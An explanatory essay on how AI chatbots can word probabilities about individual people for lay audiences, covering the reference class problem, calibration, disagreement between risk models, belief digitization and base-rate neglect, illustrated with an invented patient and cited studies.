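# How AI systems should state probabilities about individual people to lay audiences

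## What does it mean to give one person a probability?

A probability about an individual expresses how likely it is that something is true of one person, such as that she has cancer or that he will attack someone after his release from prison. Doctors, forensic scientists and parole boards routinely work with such probabilities, and people now also ask AI chatbots for them. Most of the people who ask have no training in statistics. Some will treat a probability as a fact and others will ignore it, and the wording of the answer may affect how likely either mistake is. What the wording should convey depends on what the probability refers to, which is less clear than everyday use suggests.

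Marta Lind, an invented patient, is 46 and has felt exhausted for months. She describes her symptoms to a chatbot, adds that her mother had a thyroid disease and that her own screening blood test came back positive, and asks whether she has the disease too. The chatbot answers, "You probably have it."

"Probably" could refer to two different quantities here. The event probability is the probability that something is true of the person, in this case that Marta has the disease. The answer confidence is the probability that the chatbot's answer is correct. Suppose Marta asks what share of people with her symptoms and test result have the disease, and the chatbot answers 60%. According to that answer, her event probability is 60%. The answer confidence is the probability that 60% is the right figure, which might be 95% if the figure comes from a large, well-known study and far lower if the model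 inferred it from fragments of information. The two quantities are easy to confuse when the question is yes-or-no. A model that answers "no" because the event probability is 20% has an answer confidence of 80%. If it shows only "80%" beside that answer, Marta has to work out whether this is her chance of being ill or the chatbot's chance of being right.

Two more terms, base rate and calibration, apply to groups of people. The base rate is how common the disease is in the group Marta comes from. It serves as the starting probability before anyone considers evidence about Marta herself, and Bayes' rule determines how far that evidence should move it. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match outcomes. If they are well calibrated, about 70% of all claims given a 70% probability prove true. Nobody can check calibration on Marta alone, because either outcome is compatible with a 60%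 probability that she has the disease.

### A probability and the uncertainty around it

A card drawn from a shuffled deck has a 75% probability of not being a diamond. Nobody doubts that figure, even though the card is still unknown. Statisticians call this uncertainty about the outcome aleatoric uncertainty. Marta's 60% also carries epistemic uncertainty, which means the figure itself may be wrong, because there was too little data or because a better model would have given a different number.

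Even published work sometimes confuses uncertainty about an outcome with uncertainty about its probability. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke, critics of the tools that psychologists use to predict violence, calculated a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99% for the 75% chance of winning a single card bet. In *On Individual Risk* (2018), the Cambridge statistician Philip Dawid rejects this calculation. The 75% chance is known, but the player's success rate on one deal is either 0 or 100%, and no interval usefully describes that.

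A real patient's risk estimate is often uncertain. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured this uncertainty for 100 women from a Leuven hospital who had an ovarian tumour that might be malignant. They estimated each woman's risk with models that differed in the ways researchers' models ordinarily do: regression or decision trees, one definition of tumour size or another, training patients from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. They trained a model for each of the 594 combinations of these choices on each of 100 random samples of patients, which produced 59,400 estimates for every woman.

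With the modelling choices fixed and 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of a woman's estimates spanned 4 percentage points on average. When the choices varied too, the span averaged 39 points, and for one woman it covered nearly the whole scale. With samples of only 400, the average was 46 points, so more data helped little. Some of this spread comes from weaker models among the 59,400. Malignancy was also common in this dataset (37% of tumours), which leaves more room for estimates to differ. Still, at the 10% risk threshold that doctors commonly use in such cases, an average of 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the variation between samples, so it would have spanned roughly 4 points and left out the variation due to modelling choices.

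### The reference class problem

Better data and agreed methods could narrow some of that spread. A further difficulty would remain even with perfect records. Any estimate for Marta comes from the outcomes of other people who resemble her, her reference class, and she resembles other people in many ways. Suppose a clinic's records contain these three groups (all the counts are invented):

| Reference class | People | With the disease | Rate |
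|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 40 to 49 with her symptoms | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| People with her symptoms whose mother had the disease | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| People with her symptoms and a positive blood test | 150 | 90 | 60% |

Marta belongs to every one of these groups. The rates are all correct, and only the last of them supports the word "probably".

Using everything known about Marta to choose the group does not settle her probability, because the group becomes too small. If the records hold five women in their forties with her symptoms, an affected mother and a positive test, and four of them have the disease, the estimate is 80%, but a single different outcome would have made it 60% or 100%. If the group must also match Marta's job and diet, she is the only person left in it, and her outcome is what we are trying to estimate. The choice of group also determines what counts as base rate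 and what counts as evidence. Someone who starts from the first row of the table treats the blood test as evidence about Marta, while someone who starts from the last row has already used it to define the group.

This is the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces it to the logician John Venn, who pointed out in 1866 that any individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Stern's main example is a comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues of two models that predict death in intensive care. The models were about equally good, and their average estimates across 11,320 patients differed by one percentage point. But their estimates for individual patients differed by 10 to 20 points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%. One model used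 12 risk factors and the other 13, and only three factors appeared in both.

A toy example in the same article shows why such disagreement can arise without anyone making a mistake. Six patients enter a hospital and three of them die. A useful model might sort the six into a high-risk trio, in which two die, and a low-risk trio, in which one dies. There are nine ways to do this (three ways to choose the two who die, times three ways to choose the survivor who joins them). All nine are equally accurate by the usual measures, but each patient is high-risk in some of them and low-risk in others.

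Whether a woman is classified as at high risk of breast cancer can depend on which model is used. *Variability Among Breast Cancer Risk Classification Models* compares three commonly used models in 31,115 women. With the high-risk cutoff at a 1.67% chance of diagnosis within five years, any two models classified between 21% and 26% of the women differently. With a 3% cutoff, that fell to between 5.7% and 7.9%, so the amount of disagreement depends heavily on the cutoff. *Clinical concordance between the Gail and Tyrer–Cuzick breast cancer risk models* cites another comparison of three models, in an American group of 3,219 women. One model rated 12.1% of the women as high risk and another 4.4%, and only six women were rated high risk by all three.

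### Dawid's two routes

If a woman's estimated risk changes with the model, it is unclear whether she has a risk of her own. Dawid tries to define individual risk in two ways, by reasoning from groups to individuals and from individuals to groups.

His first approach estimates an individual's risk from a group. To find the risk that a man, Sam, will die in the next 12 months, a statistician picks people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking and a few other features, and uses their death rate. Someone who thinks of probability as a long-run frequency can justify this only if those people are identical to Sam in all relevant respects, which is never quite true. Someone who thinks of probability as the odds at which a person would bet needs only to assume that the bettor knows nothing that sets Sam apart from the others. But the bettor nearly always knows something that sets a real person apart.

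Even when this looser condition holds, it need not pick out one number. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's failure rate in his other exams is a reasonable measure of his risk of failing, and so is the failure rate of other students in statistics, but the two will usually differ. Dawid sees no reason to expect that the rate will settle on a "deep" risk as more details are added to the description. Little evidence could ever bear on this, because the matching group shrinks until only the person is left.

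The second route starts from the individual. A forecaster uses any method to assign each person or each day a probability, and we then check whether the forecasts fit what happened. Dawid proposes a series of increasingly strict tests. The weakest requires that, over a long period, the average forecast of rain equal the share of days on which it rained. In a town where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces 50% passes this test without having noticed the pattern. He also passes the usual test of calibration, since it rains on half of the days to which he gave 50%. He fails if we check only the odd-numbered days. The strictest test requires the forecasts to match the outcomes in every subset of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

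If two forecasters work from the same information and both pass this last test, their forecasts must converge as the series goes on without end. Group frequencies then seem to fix a probability for each individual. Dawid still finds this unsatisfactory, for three reasons. First, the forecasts converge only in the limit, so one could change them for any finite number of people, including Marta, and still pass. Second, no method of calculation can guarantee forecasts that will pass whatever happens. Third, the probabilities depend on the information used, so a forecaster who knows Marta's test result and one who does not can give her different probabilities and both be right by this standard.

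Dawid would still make such forecasts. If asked about a prisoner up for parole, he would consider everything he knew about the man and about others like and unlike him, then state the odds at which he would bet on a violent act. Others would have reason for some limited confidence in that figure if his earlier forecasts had matched outcomes. But he would refuse to let anyone grade him on how close he came to the prisoner's "objective" individual risk, because he thinks no such thing exists.

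### What happens when two models disagree

Dawid's convergence requires endless data, but *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) shows that a modest amount can bring two disagreeing models close to agreement. The method turns their disagreement into something that can be counted.

Suppose two models estimate the risk of thyroid disease for 10,000 patients. They agree on most of them, but for 1,000 patients, including Marta, model A's estimate is 60% and model B's is 20%. No single patient's outcome can show which model is wrong, but the outcomes of the whole group can. If 300 of the 1,000 turn out to have the disease, A was 30 points too high on average and B was 10 points too low. The procedure corrects the larger error first by subtracting 30 points from A's estimate for everyone in the group, which lowers it to 30%. If the parties tolerate differences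 of no more than 5 points, the procedure repeats and adds 10 points to B's estimate, so both models give 30%.

In general, the procedure collects everyone on whom the models differ by more than a tolerance ε, and separates the people for whom A is higher from those for whom B is higher so that the differences cannot cancel out. In at least one of these groups, if it is big enough to measure, at least one model's average prediction must differ from the true average by ε/2 or more. Correcting that model reduces its average squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of this gap. In the example, the first correction removes 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009 and the second 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop, and it does so within 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the models' initial average squared errors and α is the share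 of people on whom the parties will tolerate disagreement.

At the end, the two models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of the population, and neither is less accurate than before. This holds only if both sides accept the same data as a fair sample of the same population. Roth and colleagues also stress that the procedure doesn't guarantee that the probabilities the models agree on are true. The count of outcomes could be the same whether each of the 1,000 patients had a 30% risk or 300 were certain to have the disease and 700 certain not to. Marta's new figure of 30% is again an average, for a group whose members may have nothing in common except that two models disagreed about them.

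Roth and colleagues also consider an objection on behalf of one person, whom they call Kasey. If the models agree about 99% of people and Kasey is in the remaining 1%, the guarantee doesn't help him. They concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but they argue that such people are few enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever estimate favours them.

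The procedure works well on real data. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting reoffending, credit risk and income. It finished in one to seven rounds, although the theoretical maximum was at least 344, and it nearly always reduced the disagreement to zero. With more than two models, though, the final predictions can depend on the order in which the models are reconciled. On one income dataset, one order led to a final squared error of 0.155 and another to 0.146.

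### Why calibration does not settle one person's number

Developers often defend a risk score by showing that it is calibrated, sometimes separately for men and women or for different racial groups. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) argues that calibration does not show that a person who scores 80% has an 80% chance of the predicted outcome, because that inference assumes someone has already found the right reference class.

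Her example concerns Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, 80% of white people have the outcome, as do 80% of Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the developer can truthfully report that the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 67.5% among women with a score of 8, and 70% among white women aged 20 with that score. Emily's score therefore corresponds to different probabilities depending on which of her groups is used.

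Checking more groups helps only up to a point. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group as the people it gets wrong. The medical examples show the same limit. Stern's nine ways of sorting six patients have identical calibration, and Barreñada and colleagues found that calibration and accuracy across all patients stayed stable on average while the estimates for single patients varied widely.

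Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability is the output of a method that reduces a situation to certain features and turns those features into a number, and there is no true number for it to match. People can choose a method that is calibrated on the cases they care about, and it will then predict how many of those cases turn out one way or the other. This is a good answer for a hospital or an insurer, which makes thousands of similar decisions, but a weaker one for a patient, who makes very few. Höltgen himself thinks it too much to assume that forecasts will be calibrated over a handful of grave choices, such as a treatment for breast cancer.

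Höltgen and Dawid agree that the number belongs to a group and a way of describing the person, not to the person herself. This affects how the number should be worded, which both discuss using the same example. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated she "had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer". Dawid traces the figure to the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. He doubts that she could read this as her own risk. Höltgen thinks she could, provided that everyone understands the risk to depend on the model. Jolie's wording made this dependence hard to see. She named the faulty gene she carried just before the figure, but she presented the 87% as an estimate for herself and added that the risk differs from woman to woman. Her account also lacked the age limit and the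 words "up to".

Stern advises stating a probability together with the information it is based on. He wants doctors to give the probability of a heart attack within ten years given a named set of risk factors, never just the probability of a heart attack. A published risk model comes with a list of its inputs, but readers can't tell what information a chatbot's "probably" is based on unless the chatbot states it in the same sentence.

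Someone still has to choose the group for Marta. According to Dawid, more detailed information makes a forecast sharper but harder to check against outcomes. On the invented figures, the 150 people with her symptoms and a positive test are a better basis than the 1,000 women whose rate doesn't account for the test, and a safer one than the five women who match her most closely. The answer could then read: "In this clinic's records, 90 of the 150 people with your symptoms and a positive blood test had the disease. That figure does not take into account your age or your mother's illness." The chance that the chatbot might have the records wrong is a matter of answer confidence and needs a separate sentence.

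## Do listeners treat a probable claim as a certain one?

Once the chatbot has told Marta that she probably has the disease, she is likely to wonder whether she will need time off work and whether to tell her employer. To answer these questions, she needs to consider both what happens if she is ill and what happens if she is not.

Suppose Marta has an 80% chance of missing several weeks of work this year if she has the disease and a 10% chance if she does not (these figures are invented). With a 60% probability of disease, her chance of a long absence is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. If she reasons as though she certainly has the disease, she will put that chance at 80%. Psychologists call this belief digitization, which means treating the likelier of two possibilities as certain when drawing further conclusions.

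### Snails in a lake

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, tested whether people treat a probable explanation as a certain one. Participants read about a lake that had lost both a fish and a crayfish. One species of snail could have caused both losses, or two other species could have caused one each. Participants rated the probability of each explanation. They also read how often bacteria spread in a lake under each explanation, and estimated the probability that bacteria had spread in this one.

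The researchers varied whether bacteria spread "occasionally" or "usually". If bacteria usually spread under the less likely explanation, a careful reader should somewhat raise her estimate of the chance that they spread, because that explanation may be true, but a reader who treats the more likely explanation as certain will not.

Two further experiments left out the puzzle about causes and told participants that the lake had a 65% chance of containing one snail and a 35% chance of containing another. The second also gave numbers for the words, "about 20% of the time" for "occasionally" and "about 80% of the time" for "usually". The table gives participants' average estimates of how likely it was that bacteria had spread.

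| When bacteria usually spread | Participants judged the explanations themselves | Stated 65% and 35% | Stated 65% and 35%, with numbers for "usually" and "occasionally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under neither possibility | 60.2% | 66.0% | 34.3% |
| Only under the likelier one | 70.6% | 71.5% | 64.8% |
| Only under the less likely one | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.0% |

Participants who estimated the explanations' probabilities themselves gave the less likely one a 34% chance on average, but it had no effect on their predictions. Those who read the stated probabilities repeated them almost perfectly when asked (65.4% and 34.7%), but also ignored the 35% explanation when making predictions. So people can report a probability correctly and still ignore it in the next step of their reasoning, and asking Marta what the chatbot said her chances were would not reveal the problem.

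Only the version with numbers throughout made people use the less likely possibility, and even then they used it too little. The correct answers are about 20%, 59% and 41%, so their estimates should have risen by 21 points from the first row to the last, but they rose by only 14. Johnson and his co-authors suggest that the complete set of numbers let people treat the question as arithmetic. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017), adds another possibility, that the numbers made the gap between "usually" and "occasionally" larger than readers had assumed. Without those numbers, "usually" added only 5.5 points even for the snail with a 65% chance. At that rate it should have added about 3 points for the other snail, which is hard to detect, so the middle column is weaker evidence than it looks.

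Johnson, Merchant and Keil found the same pattern in eight further studies (*Belief digitization*, 2020). People ignored the less plausible hypothesis, whether the favoured one was simpler, fitted the evidence better or just had a higher stated probability. The researchers think the cause is a limit on how well people can simulate outcomes in hypothetical worlds.

### A stated 30% chance

The effect is easier to see in a task where the wording changes people's answers more. Johnson and Hill (2017) used such a task in Experiment 1A of *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*. A foreign government is deciding whether to raise or cut public spending. Its leader is concerned about the distribution of wealth and is considering an increase, so an increase seems more likely. Participants rated the probability of each policy and then, on the same page, the probability that the American stock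 market would go up.

In Experiment 2B, analysts explicitly gave a 70% chance that spending would increase and a 30% chance that it would decrease. Participants predicted the value of a stock index three months later.

| When the market is likely to go up | Experiment 1A: average probability of a rise | Experiment 2B: average predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Under neither policy | 28.8% | +0.33% |
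| Only if spending increases (the likelier policy) | 73.0% | +3.57% |
| Only if spending decreases (the less likely policy) | 30.3% | +0.37% |

In Experiment 1A, participants gave the likelier policy an average probability of about 83%. Based on their own ratings, the figure in the bottom row should have been 37.6%, but it was 30.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure in the top row. Participants answered as if a spending cut were impossible. A version about individual companies' shares gave almost the same results.

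Perhaps a 17% chance is small enough to forget. Forgetting a 30% chance is harder to excuse, but the one in Experiment 2B also had no visible effect. If people had weighted it properly, they would have predicted a rise of 1.75% in the bottom row. People with more investing experience did no better in these experiments or the others in the series.

There are two reasons for caution. First, someone asked to name a future price may reasonably give the single most likely price and leave out the 30%. Johnson and Hill reply that practically everyone would have to read the question that way to produce these results, and the objection does not apply to Experiment 1A, which asked for a probability. Second, Johnson and Hill excluded 82 of the 200 participants in Experiment 1A and its companion, most of them for not rating the intended policy as likelier in every story. Experiment 2B needed no such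 exclusion and gave the same result.

The same shortcut could lead Marta to a bad decision about her employer. Suppose that telling him now would help her if she is ill, because he could plan lighter hours, and would hurt her if she is healthy, because he might pass her over for a promotion. If she thinks the harm would be twice as great as the help, she should wait, since the expected help (0.6 × 1) is less than the expected harm (0.4 × 2). But if she treats "she probably has it" as "she has it", she will consider only the help and tell him. Her employer may then also treat the illness as certain and start looking for her replacement.

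### Missing the uncertainty altogether

Marta knows that her illness is uncertain, even if she forgets this when she decides. Some people never notice that a forecast expresses uncertainty. They take a display of uncertainty for a display of some definite quantity, which Joslyn and Savelli (2021) call the deterministic construal error in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*.

Researchers testing weather forecasts found by accident that some people mistake a range of probable temperatures for a definite forecast. A bracket showed the range in which a temperature would fall with 80% probability, with the most likely value in the middle. Although a prominent key explained this, 36% of participants thought the top of the bracket was the daytime high and the bottom was the nighttime low. Using broken lines, blurring the ends of the bracket and moving the key did not help. When the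 researchers used plain text instead of the graphic, 94% of participants identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

Plain text does not always prevent the error. Joslyn and Savelli cite a survey in which most German respondents thought that a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Marta might similarly read "thyroid disease: 60%" as a measure of how far the disease has advanced. Most experiments would not detect this mistake because researchers tell participants beforehand that the information will be uncertain, a notice people don't get when they ask a chatbot about their health.

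Still, laypeople can make good use of numbers. In Joslyn and Savelli's own experiments, people who saw numerical probabilities made economically better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw a single-value forecast. This was as true of people with a high school education or less as of college graduates. Seeing the probabilities also offset some of the damage from false alarms and forecast errors.

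People use a 30% chance of frost sensibly but ignore a 30% chance of a spending cut. This may be because the weather forecasts gave the probability of the event people had to prepare for, while Johnson and Hill gave the probability of a policy and left people to work out what it meant for the market. Neither team compared the two kinds of statement directly. If this is the reason, it would help to tell Marta her 52% chance of a long absence from work as well as her 60% chance of disease.

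### From snails to people

Most of the experiments tested claims about subjects such as snails, stock markets and the weather, which differ a lot from judgments about one person. The few that tested claims about people mostly had similar results.

*Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* (Zhu and Murphy, 2013) describes an experiment in which people read about a hospital patient with poor eyesight who sees a figure in white approaching. The figure is probably the nurse, but in one version of the story it might be an orderly, who would be more likely to fetch clean sheets, and in another it might be the doctor, who would be more likely to answer a question about medication. Under most conditions, readers' predictions did not depend on whether the alternative was the orderly or the doctor.

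Johnson, Kim and Keil (2016), in *Explanatory Biases in Social Categorization*, adapted the snail task to social groups in an invented country. Taylor, a citizen, is business-minded and liberal. These traits fit the reputation of either one religion or an ethnic group and an occupation combined. Participants put the chance that Taylor belonged to the religion at 61.5% and to the combination at 38.5%, according to Johnson's thesis. They then estimated the chance that Taylor was formal. Their average estimate was 57.1% when neither the religious group nor the combination was usually formal, 65.4% when only the religious group was, and 56.6% when only the less likely combination was. A second study, which used clothing instead of personality, had almost the same results.

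These two studies are less convincing than the market experiments. "Usually" added only 8 or 9 points for the more likely group, so it should have added about 5 for the less likely one. The studies analyzed 49 and 60 participants, too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

People give the less likely possibility more weight when it is a threat. Zhu and Murphy gave 31 students several stories. In one, a doctor thinks Brian's sore throat is just a minor infection, but mentions a small possibility of a cold in one version and of throat cancer in the other. In other stories, a classmate might be a stalker or an estate agent might be a murderer. Predictions that fitted the threat, such as Brian needing surgery, were 10.4 points higher on average when the story mentioned the threat than when it mentioned the harmless alternative. Predictions that fitted the harmless alternative were only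 2.9 points higher when the story mentioned it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A separate group had rated the threatening predictions about 55 points more likely if the threat was real than if the harmless alternative was true. A rise of 10.4 points therefore corresponds to giving the threat a weight of roughly 19%. The stories gave no numbers, so it is impossible to say whether that is too much. But it suggests that someone who hears "he is probably harmless, though he may be stalking you" will still give some weight to the possibility of stalking.

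When Zhu and Murphy made the threat the most likely possibility, many readers didn't believe it. Readers told that Brian most likely had cancer, and might only have an infection or a cold, often answered that he probably had one of the milder illnesses. Across the stories, readers accepted the stated most likely possibility 34% of the time when it was threatening and 57% when it was not. Wishful thinking could explain this, and so could knowing that cancer is rare. In either case, a listener may treat a probable claim as false, which is the opposite of what digitization predicts.

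People also consider more than one possibility when they choose an action from a table of percentages. In one story from *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014), a professor can bring one of two careers books to a meeting with a student whose subject she has forgotten. The student has a 65% chance of studying science and a 35% chance of studying business.

| | Useful to science students | Useful to business students | Chance of being useful to this student |
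|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's book | 65% | 3% | 43% |
| Jones's book | 41% | 78% | 54% |

Someone who thinks only of science students picks Smith, while someone who weighs both subjects picks Jones. Participants tended to consider both possibilities, even when the likelier one had a 90% to 95% chance and they should have used it alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that people were not acting on an understanding of when the second possibility matters. A table may help people notice the smaller possibility without helping them weigh it correctly.

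The economics paper *Cognitive uncertainty* reports that survey respondents who estimate things like stock returns or inflation typically overstate the chance of unlikely events and understate the chance of likely ones. This pulls probabilities toward the middle of the scale, while digitization pushes them to the ends. The same person may do both, giving a cautious estimate when asked for a probability and then forgetting that caution when reasoning from it. Still, we can't assume that listeners always exaggerate what they hear.

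### Rounding to save effort

Johnson defends digitization as a way to keep reasoning manageable. Predicting how regulators will treat a bank might require knowing what the bank will do, which depends on what Congress does, which depends on the central bank. Ten such steps with two options each produce 1,024 possible paths. Someone who can follow only one path does best to take the most likely option at each step.

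This is a reasonable defence when there are many steps, but Marta has only two possibilities to compare. She eventually has to choose whether to tell her employer, but it is a mistake to treat the more likely possibility as certain before she has compared the consequences.

Treating each probable step as certain can also make an unlikely outcome seem likely. Suppose Marta has a 60% chance of having a disease, and 70% of people with the disease need surgery. Her chance of having the disease and needing surgery for it is only 42%. A chatbot can multiply the two probabilities and give her that figure, instead of saying that she probably has the disease and will probably need surgery if she does.

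## Why do listeners ignore base rates, and what helps?

Marta's probability of having the disease should depend on both how common it is among people like her and her blood test result. Listeners who are told both often use only the test result. This error, called base-rate neglect, can mislead people even when every number they hear is correct.

### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

The best-known early experiment on base-rate neglect is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, which they believed had been chosen at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One of the men was Jack, a careful and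 conservative 45-year-old who enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

On average, people told that 30 of the 100 men were engineers put the chance that a described man was an engineer at 50%, and people told that 70 were engineers put it at 55%. The gap should have been much larger. If 50% is right for a description in the first group, Bayes' rule gives about 84% for the same description in the second. People knew how to use the base rate, because they answered 30% and 70% when they had no information about a man. But they ignored it when given even a useless description. Dick was described as 30, married, able and popular with his colleagues, which fits an engineer as well as a lawyer, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups.

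Kahneman and Tversky argue that people ignore base rates because they judge probability by resemblance. Jack resembles a typical engineer just as much whether the room holds 30 engineers or 70. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a description of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable student, and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. Their ranking almost perfectly matched other people's ranking of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field (a correlation of 0.97). More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, a single category that people estimated had about three times as many students. They relied on the description even though they thought the kind of personality test behind it rarely led to correct predictions.

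Resemblance cannot explain why people ignore the base rate in the taxicab problem, because there is no description to match. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. In tests, he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cabs, he would call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green, but also 17 of the 85 Blue ones. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41%.

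In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave this problem to 52 people. The median and most common answers were both 80%, and only about 10% of people answered near 41%. The result was the same when the witness's testimony came before the numbers of cabs.

Bar-Hillel thinks people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to them. She cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic in which people chose between three arguments about the taxi case. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, although one of the three was correct.

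Bar-Hillel then used the same numbers in a different story. A pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right four times out of five points to the second motor. This time the median estimate of the probability that the second motor was at fault was 40%, perhaps because a record of breakdowns seems to describe the motor itself, while the number of Blue cabs seems unrelated to this particular cab. But this remedy was unreliable, since median answers ranged from 38% to 75% across seven stories she wrote to make the base rate and the new evidence seem equally relevant.

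### A screening example

Suppose that 1% of the general population has Marta's disease. The blood test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. A man with no symptoms takes the test and it comes back positive. Bayes' rule gives the probability that he is ill:

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) ÷ P(positive)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that he is ill given a positive test. The top of the fraction is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The bottom covers both ways of testing positive, so it also includes the false alarms, 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891. The two add up to 0.0981, and dividing 0.009 by 0.0981 gives about 9%.

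The same calculation is easier with 1,000 people:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Well | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill, which is again about 9%.

A doctor could truthfully tell this man that the test is about 90% accurate, since it gives the right result for 90% of the ill, 91% of the well and 91% of everyone. But he will probably take this to mean that his own result is 90% likely to be right. Bar-Hillel describes the same reasoning about the taxi witness, who is right 80% of the time and so seems to have an 80% chance of being right in this case. The mistake is to confuse the share of ill people who test positive, which is 90%, with the share of people who test positive who are ill, which is what the man wants to know. In court, a version of this mistake is called the prosecutor's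 fallacy.

Marta, unlike the man, has symptoms. In the clinic's invented records, 120 of 1,000 women in their forties with her symptoms had the disease. If the test works equally well for them, it flags 108 of those 120 and about 79 of the other 880. So 108 of the 187 women who test positive are ill, or about 58%, close to the 60% that the clinic found among people with her symptoms and a positive test. The same positive result means a 9% chance of disease for the man and a 58% chance for Marta, and neither of them could work out which figure applies from the test's accuracy alone.

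Medical training does not reliably prevent people from ignoring base rates. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to varying degrees when answering clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone before a scan that detects 85% of fractures and correctly clears 75% of healthy wrists. After a positive scan, the chance of a fracture is only about 15%.

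### Counts instead of percentages

The counts in the table are natural frequencies, which are easier to work with because they already include the base rate. The 9 and the 89 come from the same 1,000 people, so the listener only has to add them and work out what share of the total the 9 makes up. Counts lack this advantage when they only restate the two percentages, as in "90 of every 100 ill people test positive, and 9 of every 100 well people do." The listener would still have to factor in the base rate herself.

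Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published the first influential comparison of the two formats in 1995. According to the review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, 48% of their participants solved such problems with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 38.8% of managers' answers were correct with natural frequencies and 19.7% with percentages. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) found in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that the benefit extends to harder problems, such as those with more than one test or more than two possible diseases.

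A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs gives lower figures, 24% correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The format makes a large difference, but about three quarters of people still get the answer wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that many of these people converted the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues suggest that people may stick to a familiar method even when an easier one is available.

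Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage propose that human minds evolved to handle counts, since people kept track of how often things happened long before anyone invented probabilities. Others, including Barbey and Sloman in a 2007 review, think counts help because they show how the groups nest, with the 9 inside the 98 and the 98 inside the 1,000. If they are right, anything that makes the nesting clear should work about as well, such as a diagram or percentages of the whole population (0.9% of everyone is ill and tests positive, and 8.9% is well and tests positive). The finding that many people abandon the counts they are given fits this second view slightly better, because people who evolved to handle counts should tend to keep them. The disagreement matters little for a speaker, because a sentence that names the whole group and then its parts should help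 under either theory.

People in these experiments had to work out the answer themselves. A chatbot can do the arithmetic and tell Marta the result, so the 24% is weak evidence of how many people would understand "108 of the 187 women who test positive have the disease". It may be harder to get someone who has just heard that a test is 90% accurate to believe a result of 9%. Showing Marta the 89 false alarms gives her a reason to believe it. But counts can also make some risks more frightening, which matters most in predictions of violence.

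### Is the problem overstated?

In a much-debated 1996 review, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that researchers had exaggerated base-rate neglect. People in most experiments gave base rates some weight, and how much depended on the task. He also doubted that textbook problems set a fair standard for real life, where several different base rates may apply and none may be reliable.

Some of the evidence supports him. Even in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the 5-point difference between the groups was too large to be due to chance. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, suspected that participants did not treat the descriptions as randomly drawn. When people drew the descriptions themselves, their answers came closer to Bayes' rule. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that the usual test problems may cause the neglect they are supposed to measure,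 by overwhelming people with statistical concepts.

But a 5-point difference is far less than Bayes' rule requires, and the most common answer to the taxicab problem ignored the base rate entirely. Koehler's point about competing base rates is the reference class problem again, but a listener who has a clear and relevant base rate is still wrong to ignore it. Marta's situation is also more like the laboratory than everyday life. She reads a few figures once, without the experience of a doctor who has learned from hundreds of positive tests how often they are wrong.

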